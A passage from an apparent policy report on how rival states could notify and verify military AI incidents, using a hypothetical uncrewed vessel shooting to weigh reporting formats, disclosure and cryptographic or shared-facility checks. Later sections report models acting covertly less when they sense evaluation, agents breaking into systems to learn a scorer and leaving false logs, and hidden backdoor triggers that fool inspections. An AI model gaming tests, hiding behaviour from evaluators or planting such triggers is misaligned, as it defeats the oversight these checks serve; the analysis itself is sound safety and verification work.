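A notice after the shooting could keep B from treating one shot as the start of an attack. It would reveal little if B already knew that its boat had been hit and was burning. AI agents create the same need for assurance. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says that if agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

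Civilian reporting systems offer some ready-made fields for incident reports. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) finds that existing databases differ in what they record and that some lack the detail needed for analysis. For the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible fields from four existing systems. Their paper, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, keeps 29 of them and makes seven mandatory. Elmgren and Koh list this framework among the templates the United States and China could draw on.

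Perset and colleagues wanted anyone to be able to file a report, mainly so that policymakers could learn from it. A duty officer can skip many of the report's fields, such as the industry concerned and the software licence. The mandatory fields are a bigger problem because they include the AI system's role in the incident and supporting material, neither of which A would have in the first hour. The date, the country and the action taken are optional, although B needs them first. A center would have to reverse these priorities.

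The sample below applies the format to the uncrewed vessel. In it, the vessel fired at 02:14 and A sends the message at about 02:50.

| Field | Sample entry | When A could fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Naval duty officer at A's center; message 1 | Within an hour |
| Event | One of A's uncrewed vessels fired on one of B's patrol boats | Within an hour |
| Time and position | 02:14; latitude and longitude to the nearest minute | Within an hour |
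| Harm | Physical; A does not know the number of casualties | Within an hour, for B to correct |
| Severity | Serious incident | Within an hour, provisionally |
| System | Vessel of the type named in the patrol notice; A withholds the software version | Within an hour |
| Autonomy setting | The software could fire without a person approving the shot | Within an hour if the data link was working, otherwise days |
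| Orders | A has found no order to fire | Within an hour, provisionally; days to confirm |
| Action taken | At 02:33 A ordered its other vessels in the area to hold fire | Within an hour |
| Remaining danger | The vessel still responds to commands; B's ships should stay 5 nautical miles away | Within an hour |
| Next message | By 04:00, even if A has no news | Within an hour |
| Role of the AI system | Under investigation | Days |
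| Other AI systems involved | Under investigation | Days |
| Supporting material | To follow | Days |
| Steps to reproduce the fault | To follow, or withheld | Weeks, if ever |

The fields for orders, remaining danger and the next message are additions, because a civilian regulator needs them less. Perset and colleagues include a field for autonomy, but it records the highest level at which a system can operate. B would care more about the autonomy setting in use when the shot was fired.

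In the first message, "A has found no order to fire" is better than the stronger claim "nobody ordered this", because it will still have been true if investigators learn a week later that a local officer gave the order. A promise to write again by 04:00 also gives B's commanders a reason to wait.

After some days, A could fill in the AI system's role by choosing from a short list. Puscas sorts the technical risks of military AI into attacks on the software, weaknesses within it, and problems between it and its users. A could answer B's main question by naming one of the three, without describing the fault.

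Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, also separates the notice from the explanation. Under his plan, American AI companies would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency would then investigate the cause. Twenty-four hours is much too long for A and B, but his definition of an incident could help them. Before releasing a system, a company would write down its claims that the system is safe, with the evidence for each, and any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident.

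If A had told B that its vessels never fire first, the shooting would clearly count, whatever the casualties, and so would a first shot that missed. A might dislike this rule because it would have to report near misses that B never noticed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries and discusses how mandatory thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels. A and B could likewise require a notice whenever a weapon fires without orders and leave the reporting of near misses voluntary.

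### Rules for firing and stopping

General rules would help B avoid setting off A's software by accident. If B knows that A's vessels treat a targeting radar as a hostile act, B's captains can leave their targeting radars off when one of those vessels approaches. The rules cannot explain a malfunction, since a malfunction breaks them, but they may help B spot one. If A has announced that its vessels never fire first and one of them does, B has some reason to suspect a fault, although A may also have lied about the rule.

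Exact rules would be easy to exploit. If A announced that its vessels fire on boats that ignore a warning and come within 500 metres, B could keep a boat at 510 metres. A rule about when vessels hold fire could expose a greater weakness. If A's vessels hold fire whenever they lose contact with their operators, which is a sensible precaution, B could use that knowledge to stop them from firing by jamming their radios. A might therefore ask ships to stay a kilometre away without revealing the true firing distance or the effect of jamming.

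A could also describe the rules for its own officials. The 2023 workshop record by Shoker and colleagues suggests that states publish how they approve AI-enabled systems, name the officials responsible, or define which capabilities need extra approval. It credits the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons with some progress on this. Such information would give B's government a better idea of whether a junior officer could have sent out an armed vessel on his own authority, but it wouldn't tell B's captains how close they can sail.

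### Test results as a data exchange

Before anything goes wrong, test results could show a rival how a system tends to behave. In 2024, Shoker and colleagues proposed that states share such results, as a modern counterpart to the data exchanges of the Cold War. The results would come from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and from red teaming, in which people try to make a model fail.

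The argument starts from states' uncertainty about each other's AI. Without evidence from tests, a government can bluff by overstating or understating its systems' abilities, and states are unlikely to accept a code of conduct that has no scientific baseline. Tests can supply that baseline while revealing little about how a model works, because they record its outputs. Shared results may also help governments agree on which risks are real, which the article treats as necessary for any confidence-building measure to attract members.

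Shoker and colleagues then make a claim that bears directly on A and B. If a state has disclosed a fault and the fault later causes an incident, its statement that the system malfunctioned "may be more credible". They do not work out how much more credible, but some invented numbers show how the effect could arise. Suppose A told B months ago that its classifier can mistake patrol boats for attackers in heavy rain. After the shooting, B first puts the odds of a malfunction against a deliberate attack at 1 to 4. B then considers the weather:

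$$\text{odds after rain} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of malfunctions that happen in rain}}{\text{share of deliberate attacks that happen in rain}}.$$

If 80% of such malfunctions happen in heavy rain, which falls on 10% of nights, and deliberate attacks are equally likely on any night, a shot in the rain multiplies the odds of a malfunction by eight, making them 2 to 1. B's own crew can confirm the weather. On a dry night, the same disclosure would count against A, lowering the odds to 1 to 18. A disclosure made in advance is persuasive because it ties A to one explanation. If A had first mentioned rain the morning after, B could suspect that A had picked an excuse to fit the weather.

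A could abuse the disclosure by waiting for a rainy night to attack. Once B suspects this, it should assume that deliberate attacks are as likely to happen in the rain as malfunctions are, so the odds stay at 1 to 4.

Disclosure also helps only with faults that A has found, admitted and not repaired. A navy that knows its vessels shoot at patrol boats in the rain should keep them in port when it rains, and B would demand that. The faults that surprise everyone are mostly ones the owner did not know about. The mechanism that Shoker and colleagues describe is sound, but it probably applies to a minority of accidents.

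Test results can also expose weaknesses. A state would reveal least by explaining how it tests its systems and what minimum standard they must meet, without reporting scores. Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing, which seem to be information of this kind. CNAS (2023) argues that working with adversaries as well as allies on testing could reduce accidents and the escalation that follows them.

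A state could go further and share a system card, a document that sets out a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of red teaming. Shoker and colleagues' workshop record recommends that cards for defence systems also cover the danger that operators will rely too much on the system. It cites the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone that a UN report in 2021 described as a lethal autonomous weapon used in Libya. Experts argued over that description. Outsiders could have learned from a card what the drone could do without an operator, though not what it did on a given day.

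Joint red teaming would let officers from both states watch a model fail in a controlled setting. Shoker and colleagues think the states could even exchange the prompts their red teams use if trust grew. That would be a big step for a military system, because a prompt that makes a model fail in a test may also make it fail in a war.

Companies have their own reasons to withhold information. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation" (Khaleej Times). American laboratories face rules that restrict sharing weapons-related information with foreigners. According to the workshop record, many of them avoid controlled information when they red-team their models.

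### Logs of a particular event

A log could show B what happened on board in the minute before the shot. It might contain the sensor readings, the label the software gave the patrol boat, the confidence score, any messages from shore and the command to fire. If no message from shore came before the shot, an admiral is less likely to have ordered the attack that night, though he could still have ordered it before the vessel sailed.

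B would also learn from the same log the range of A's sensors, what the classifier is designed to detect and how long it takes to produce a result. A could share only the times of incoming messages and of the firing command, and B would still learn whether anyone had contacted the vessel.

Even a complete and honest log would often not show why an AI system acted as it did. Ortega notes that researchers cannot yet reliably extract an explanation of why a system produced a given output. People also contribute to many failures. One example in the workshop record is the 2017 collision of the USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors. New touchscreen controls and the crew's confusion about their settings contributed to the accident. A log of the steering commands would not have shown that the crew had misunderstood the screen.

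An AI agent's log may be false, as in the Hugging Face break-in, and a government could pass it on in good faith. B would also need a way to check that A had not edited the file.

### Why AI is harder to describe than a missile

A notice about a missile stays accurate until the launch because the missile does not change, but A's navy can change the software on every vessel overnight. A fault that A disclosed in March may be gone by April, and the repair may have introduced a new one. If A reported every update, B would receive a stream of messages that nobody could interpret, and would also learn how fast A's engineers work. A more manageable rule would be to report only updates that change when a vessel may fire or that make an earlier disclosure untrue.

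Surroundings also matter more for an AI system than for a missile. A missile's path depends mostly on physics that both sides understand, while a classifier's output may depend on rain, glare, the paint on a hull or another AI system nearby. Perset and colleagues include a field for incidents that arise from several AI systems interacting. A cannot properly test for such interactions without B's systems, which B will not lend.

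Tests also sample only a small part of what a system may do. Suppose A runs $n$ independent trial encounters and the vessel never fires wrongly. The rate $p$ of wrong shots could still be as high as the value that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or about } p = \frac{3}{n},$$

at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 3,000 clean trials, the vessel might still fire wrongly once in every 1,000 encounters. If A's fleet meets 5,000 ships a year, that allows five wrong shots. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real encounters, which is least likely to be true in a crisis. For large language models, Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that human testers cannot spend enough time prompting a model to reveal everything it can do.

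Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research looked for covert actions by models, such as withholding information relevant to the task. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation, and the experiments gave evidence that this awareness itself made them act covertly less often. A model may therefore appear safer in tests than it is in use.

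METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack points to a related problem. The agents seem to have broken in mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. A good score from such agents might reflect what they had learned about the scorer more than how they would behave elsewhere.

These findings concern language models and agents built on them. The classifier on A's vessel only sorts images and probably cannot detect that it is being tested, but a language model that plans patrols or advises a commander might be able to. A could then honestly send B excellent test results, and both navies would be wrong about what the model does at sea.

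### The danger that a rival exploits a disclosure

B could exploit whatever A discloses. If B learns that A's vessels mistake patrol boats for attackers in the rain, it could send an old boat out in a storm, let a vessel sink it and blame A for starting a war. The workshop record notes that research on a model's safety is separate from research on its performance, so states might cooperate on safety while keeping the rest to themselves. That separation works for a chatbot that should refuse to help build a bomb, but a fault in a weapon is often both a danger to bystanders and a weakness in battle.

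A could wait until it has repaired a fault before disclosing it. B could no longer exploit the fault once every vessel had the new software. But the disclosure would not support A's account of the next accident, because the fault would be gone by then. A would still gain a record of admitting its mistakes.

A could also combine many events into one figure, for example by reporting that its uncrewed fleet fired without orders three times in a year. B would learn how often such accidents happen, which should affect its first guess about whether a later shooting was an accident. It would not learn the weather or the type of vessel, so it could neither recreate the conditions to trigger a shot nor check whether a particular shot fits the pattern. Other industries protect people who report faults by removing their names, but this cannot work between two states because each knows who sent the message.

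The most useful reply may be to describe effects and leave out causes. A could warn that its vessels may misidentify small boats in heavy rain and ask B to keep two miles away in such weather, without revealing whether the camera, the radar or the classifier is at fault. Tencent's statement about its agents similarly described unintended browsing without giving a technical explanation. B's crews could act on A's warning the same day, and B could check whether a later shooting matched it. B could still stage an incident, but it would have to sacrifice a boat and anyone aboard.

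A can also choose which faults to disclose. A vessel can fire when it should not, or fail to fire when it should. B needs to hear about mistaken shots because it might take them for an attack. A has no need to disclose failures to fire, which will not start a war by accident and would be much more useful to an attacker. But the two kinds of error can share a cause, since whatever confuses a classifier in the rain may also make it miss real attackers. A would have to check for this before sending the warning, and if it found a shared cause, it would probably do better to repair the fault first.

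## How could a rival check what a center tells it?

A could fill in every field of its notice about the shooting and still falsely report a malfunction, and the notice would look the same as an honest one. B therefore needs evidence that A could easily supply after an accident but rarely after an attack. B can collect some of this evidence with its own radar. The most ambitious kind would come from jointly examining the vessel's software and log on shared computers. Only parts of the technology for this exist, built by companies and research institutes for civilian AI.

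### How far a denial should move B

Suppose B's leaders think there is a 60% chance that A ordered the shot. A's center then reports that nobody did. B estimates that A would send this message after 95% of accidents, but also after 70% of deliberate attacks, because a denial costs little. These numbers are invented. B's new belief is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{message}) = \frac{0.60 \times 0.70}{0.60 \times 0.70 + 0.40 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.42}{0.80} \approx 53\%.$$

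In 100 such cases, 60 attacks would be followed by 42 false messages and 40 accidents by 38 true ones, so more than half of the 80 messages would be lies.

Now suppose that, instead of the message, B obtains evidence that appears after 80% of accidents but only 5% of attacks:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{evidence}) = \frac{0.60 \times 0.05}{0.60 \times 0.05 + 0.40 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.03}{0.35} \approx 9\%.$$

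This evidence is much more persuasive than the message because it so rarely appears after an attack, even though it is missing after one accident in five. If A learned to fake the evidence in 40% of attacks, seeing it would lower B's belief that there was an attack only to 43%.

If A sends no message after its navy has had time to discover the shooting, B's estimate of the chance of an attack rises to 90%, using the same numbers. A center that both sides expect to use therefore makes it harder for A to say nothing. If A promises the stronger evidence and then fails to produce it, B's estimate rises to 88%, so an honest government should promise only what it can deliver.

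B does not have to be certain before it decides to wait. Let $p$ be the chance of an attack, $W$ the harm B suffers by waiting if the shot was deliberate, and $R$ the harm of striking back if it was an accident. Waiting is better when

$$\frac{R}{W} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If a mistaken war would be twice as bad as a delay, B should wait even if the chance of an attack is 60%. But if B fears that a second, much larger attack is coming, waiting may look five times as harmful as a mistaken strike. B should then wait only if the chance of an attack is below about 17%, and it would need the stronger evidence, not just the bare message, to bring the chance that low.

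### Acts and sensors

A can make its account more believable by doing something that would harm its own plans if it were lying. This is called a costly signal. For example, A's center could announce that all vessels of the same type will return to port, and say how many there are and when they will arrive by. B would count them on radar as they leave the area. After a real malfunction, A would want the vessels back anyway until it found the fault, but if the shot was the start of a larger attack, the recall would take away the forces A needed for the next step.

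A could still cheat by leaving a few vessels out of the recall, or by attacking with submarines or missiles. And if A only wanted to fire one shot and see how B reacted, it would lose just a few days of patrols by recalling its vessels. The recall is therefore better evidence that no second attack is coming than that the first shot was an accident. In the first hours, though, B mostly needs to know whether a second attack is coming.

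B can also use its sensors to check details of A's story. If A reports that it ordered its other vessels to hold fire at 02:33, B's receivers may have picked up a burst of radio traffic at that time, and its radar may show the vessels slowing down soon afterwards. Satellite images from a third country could show whether A had moved its warships out of port before the shooting, as a government that expected retaliation might do. But A knows roughly what B can see, so it could deliberately leave its fleet in port and load the attack order before the vessel sailed.

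These checks need no new technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), low-tech methods will likely be critical if states need to verify AI agreements soon. The paper covers AI development, but the same is probably true of verifying incidents.

### A fingerprint deposited in advance

A log could help explain the shot, but B would suspect that A had edited it. Cryptography offers a partial solution. A program can compute a short string, called a hash, from any file. If anyone changes the file, the string changes too, and nobody can work back from the string to the contents. A party that hands over the hash commits itself to the file without revealing it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) builds much of its approach on such commitments.

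Before the vessel sails, A could deposit the fingerprint of its software with B's center. At sea, the vessel's recorder could fingerprint each ten-second segment of its log and send the result to both centers, which would note when it arrived. After the shooting, A would hand over the relevant part of the log, and B would compute its fingerprints again. If they matched the ones sent from the vessel, A could not have changed that part of the log since the recorder sent them.

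A log of the shot cannot exist before the shot, so the fingerprint would have to reach B within seconds, before anyone on shore could write a false version. If the vessel had lost contact, as might well happen in a malfunction, B would receive nothing for the minute that mattered most to it.

A would also worry that a recorder supplied by B might leak secrets, and B would worry that one supplied by A might produce false fingerprints. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for data centers that would not require either state to trust a chip made by the other. It would hash all the traffic entering or leaving the building and send only the hashes to the other state. A passive glass splitter would copy the outgoing light, so the data center's owner could see everything that left and recompute the hashes itself.

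The other state would then pick hashes at random and demand a check of the data behind them. If a share $f$ of the records is false, $k$ random checks find at least one false record with probability

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

If 0.1% of reports are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic the data center handles. This works well against a state that has to cheat often, but it would work badly against a single lie. If one record in a million were false, 3,200 checks would have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. After a shooting, B would know which record to ask for, so routine checks would mainly show that the recorder normally works.

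A fingerprint also doesn't show whether the original record was true. A could write software that attacks on a secret command and enters "target misidentified" in the log. It could also hide a second computer on board, unconnected to the recorder. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online exchange about verifying AI agreements, raises a similar problem on a larger scale, where a government could do its forbidden work in a data center the other side doesn't know about. The proposer of the verification scheme under discussion agreed that this was very important but treated it as a separate problem.

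### Inside a shared computing facility

Even if B trusted the fingerprint, A might refuse to hand over a log that reveals so much about the vessel. A shared computing facility would check the log without showing it to B. Harack and colleagues call their version a "neutral mutually verified data center". The two states would build, maintain and guard it together on neutral territory, and neither would have access to the data inside.

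Harack and colleagues designed it to check whether a state follows rules on AI development and use. Applied to the vessel, it might work as follows:

1. Engineers from both states inspect the computers before installation. Both states then monitor the hardware so that nobody can alter it.
2. B supplies a test program. It may keep parts of the test secret, so that A cannot prepare software to pass it, but A must be able to confirm that the program cannot carry data out.
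3. A sends in the vessel's software and log in encrypted form. The facility computes their fingerprints and compares them with those A deposited earlier.
4. The computers run the recorded sensor data through the software to see whether it fires again without an order.
5. Both states receive the same short answer in a format they agreed in advance, such as "fingerprints match: yes; software fires without an order: yes".
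6. The facility erases A's data, in a way that A can verify.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working draft by Cankaya, proposes doing the examination inside the inspected state's data center. That state's secrets would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. Three small computer clusters would do the work, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. Each would receive the same data, and no answer would leave unless all three agreed. The installation might fit in three server racks, which would make it easier to guard than a data center. But B would have to rely on equipment on A's territory, so it would need inspectors there.

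In Cankaya's design, the powerful computer that repeats the calculation would not be given the expected result, so a rigged machine could not just return the claimed answer. The two states would also limit the number of failed runs, because a rigged device could leak one bit of secret information with each deliberate failure, and enough failures would add up to a message.

Repeating an AI calculation exactly is hard because different chips and software can round numbers differently. For language models, Cankaya proposes that the owner record the chip type, the exact model, the software version and how many requests the chip processed together. A's navy would probably have to record similar details on every patrol, since it could not reconstruct them reliably after an accident.

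A simpler method is to let a person read the records. Under one option in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a representative of the other state would study them in a controlled room and take away only what he could remember. This may protect a company's computing records well enough, but remembering a single number about a weapon, such as the distance at which its classifier fails, could help the other state greatly in a war. The paper suggests that an AI agent might one day replace the representative and report only its conclusion.

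Earlier nuclear cooperation suggests that joint work would be difficult. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews a study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing the more complex technologies took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. Engineers would also have to cooperate closely to build a shared computing facility, even though the facility is supposed to reduce the need for trust.

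The facility could also mistake an attack that A had planned for a malfunction. A could train the vessel's classifier to mistake a boat for an attacker whenever it sees a certain pattern of lights, then wait for a boat that shows the pattern. The facility's computers would reproduce the "error", and both states would be correctly told that the software had fired without an order. Cankaya lists detecting such hidden triggers, known as backdoors, as an unsolved problem. B could ask the facility to run the software on thousands of other recorded encounters and report only how often the same error occurs. If it also occurred in ordinary conditions, an accident would be a more likely explanation, though A would have revealed something about its error rate.

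An AI agent that broke into a network would be harder to examine than the vessel. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme cannot by itself verify calculations that use outside tools such as the internet. The facility could rerun the agent, but the websites and servers it interacted with would no longer respond the same way.

### The precedent of information barriers

Arms control researchers faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a warhead, while its owner wants to hide the design. An information barrier solves this by measuring the object and revealing only an agreed answer. Cankaya describes two examples. CIVET analyses radiation readings with jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and inspectors see only "go" or "no go". TRIS uses custom hardware built only to analyse a compressed radiation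 spectrum in an isolated environment.

A shared computing facility follows the same principle but would be much more complicated. An information barrier can use a very simple computer because it always runs the same test on the same kind of reading. Repeating an AI calculation takes powerful, programmable chips, which have many more places to hide a fault. Cankaya writes that three decades of research have produced no mutually trusted electronics for treaty inspections beyond extremely simple chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". His own design therefore gives each side its own computers and compares the results.

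A correct report from a shared computing facility also leaves more unresolved than one from a barrier. Once a barrier correctly reports that an object is a warhead, the inspector has learned what he came to find out. But even if the facility correctly reports that A's software fired without an order, B still has to consider whether A designed it to do so.

### What exists so far

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe the nearest working example in *Double Blind Evals*. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret questions without showing the questions to Google or the model to the evaluators. The model and the questions went into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides could check that fingerprint before sending anything in, and the enclave ran only code that both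 had approved. One test used questions from MLCommons, an industry group, with the research institute AVERI as a partner, and another used questions from Singapore's AI safety institute.

A smaller trial in 2024 involved Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. It ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a dataset, so it tested the method without having both a secret model and secret data to protect.

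The Google tests show that two organisations can each keep a secret and still share a result. But the organisations were cooperating, and they had to trust Google more than a rival state would. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that verified the enclave's signature. The evaluators could not inspect all of the software because part of it was proprietary, and AVERI accepted this. The method also fails if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together to break it, which China would have little reason to rule out if both companies were American.

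Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks today's enclaves are probably secure enough for commercial models but not for state secrets. He warns that it might be "foolhardy" to expect one to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes its pilot system for repeating AI calculations on a rack of Nvidia chips. It also says that the startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed where researchers can attack verification tools.

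| Part | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Secret questions put to a secret model in an enclave | Tested with civilian partners |
| System for repeating AI calculations | Pilot under construction |
| Testbed for attacking verification tools | In operation |
| Device that fingerprints a data center's traffic | Design; a small team might build a demonstration in a few months |
| Three separate clusters that compare answers | Working draft |
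| Shared computing facility on neutral territory | Outline |

Harack and colleagues expect states to be able to verify rules for data centers after five years of serious effort, but they rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" by then. They suggest that states could bring mobile AI devices to a joint facility, where engineers from both sides would inspect the hardware. Of these proposals, this comes closest to an examination of A's vessel, but none includes a method for investigating why a weapon fired.

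Harack and colleagues also imagine military data centers inside shipping containers. Both states would inspect a container, and its owner would then move it to a secret place while the other state monitored it remotely. The monitoring could still reveal the location, because the other state could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and work out where the container was from when its sensors reacted. Harack and colleagues call the idea "highly speculative".

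Armed forces are currently more interested in keeping rivals out. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends national security facilities that would protect AI models from advanced foreign attackers, and says states can build them now with proven technology. The facilities would use some of the same parts as Cankaya's design, such as one-way data links. A government that has just built one will not readily take its model to a building it shares with the rival it is protecting the model from.

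### Would a center encourage lies?

A government can easily send a false excuse through a center. It could also use a hotline, but an official form with a reference number might make the lie seem more credible. B can reduce this danger by judging every message, whatever the channel, by how likely A would be to send it after an attack.

Supporters of such channels can reply that repeated dealings punish lies. If B catches A in a false report, it will stop believing A's later reports, including the true ones. Cankaya draws on a rule from computer security, by which a cheater who wants to stay hidden is deterred when

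$$\text{chance of detection} \times \text{cost of being caught} > \text{expected gain}.$$

Suppose B has a 20% chance of discovering A's lie, and A would lose 10 units if caught. A's expected loss is 2 units, so it has no reason to lie for a smaller gain. This could deter A from using false excuses for minor provocations, but not from lying to cover the first strike of a war, because A would then gain much more and would no longer care whether B believed its next notice.

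The punishment for being caught lying is also smaller than it looks. In the example with invented numbers, A's denial lowered B's belief from 60% to 53%. If B caught A lying and then assumed that A was as likely to deny an attack as to report an accident, the next denial would leave B's belief at 60%. A would lose only the ability to lower that belief by seven percentage points. It would lose much more if B also stopped trusting A's patrol notices, log fingerprints and other evidence. Repeated dealings therefore restrain a government more when the center carries useful information every week than when it sends a message once in five years.

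However, B may never find out that A lied, since an admiral's secret order might stay hidden for decades. Cankaya sees a related difficulty in technical checks, where a mismatch does not show whether someone cheated or a machine failed. The checks deter less if the inspected state can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement will collapse under false alarms if the other state treats every mismatch as cheating. Cankaya proposes that both sides test the system to learn which errors are normal, and agree beforehand on steps that reveal progressively more until they can determine the cause. He has not worked out those steps.

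Either side could also use the channel for deception unrelated to excuses. A could disclose a weakness that its vessels do not have, so that B prepares for the wrong battle. B could write a test program that looks harmless but copies part of A's classifier. The fingerprints do not prevent the false disclosure, since A would be committing to a document it wrote to mislead. The best protection against the test program is to limit its output to a very short answer, such as "yes" or "no", which leaves little room for stolen data.

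A center can create false confidence even if nobody lies. After years of accurate notices, B's officers might take a message as proof and stand down too early. Critics of the JDEC made a similar point about trusting the other side's data in a crisis. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that trusted, confidential ways to check claims could help limit escalation between states. But a check could have the opposite effect if it shows less than its users think. For example, if the facility confirms that A's software fired without an order, B's minister may conclude that A is innocent.

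B can guard against this by delaying its response when it gets a message, without lowering its defences. It could hold back its aircraft for two hours, keep its boats well away from A's vessels and watch for the recall. B would then avoid a mistaken strike if A is honest, and would lose two hours but still be ready for a second attack if A is lying. The fingerprint check could follow the same day, and the joint examination weeks later. The examination would come too late to affect B's first decision, but if A had agreed to it before the crisis, A would know on the first night that B might later test its story.
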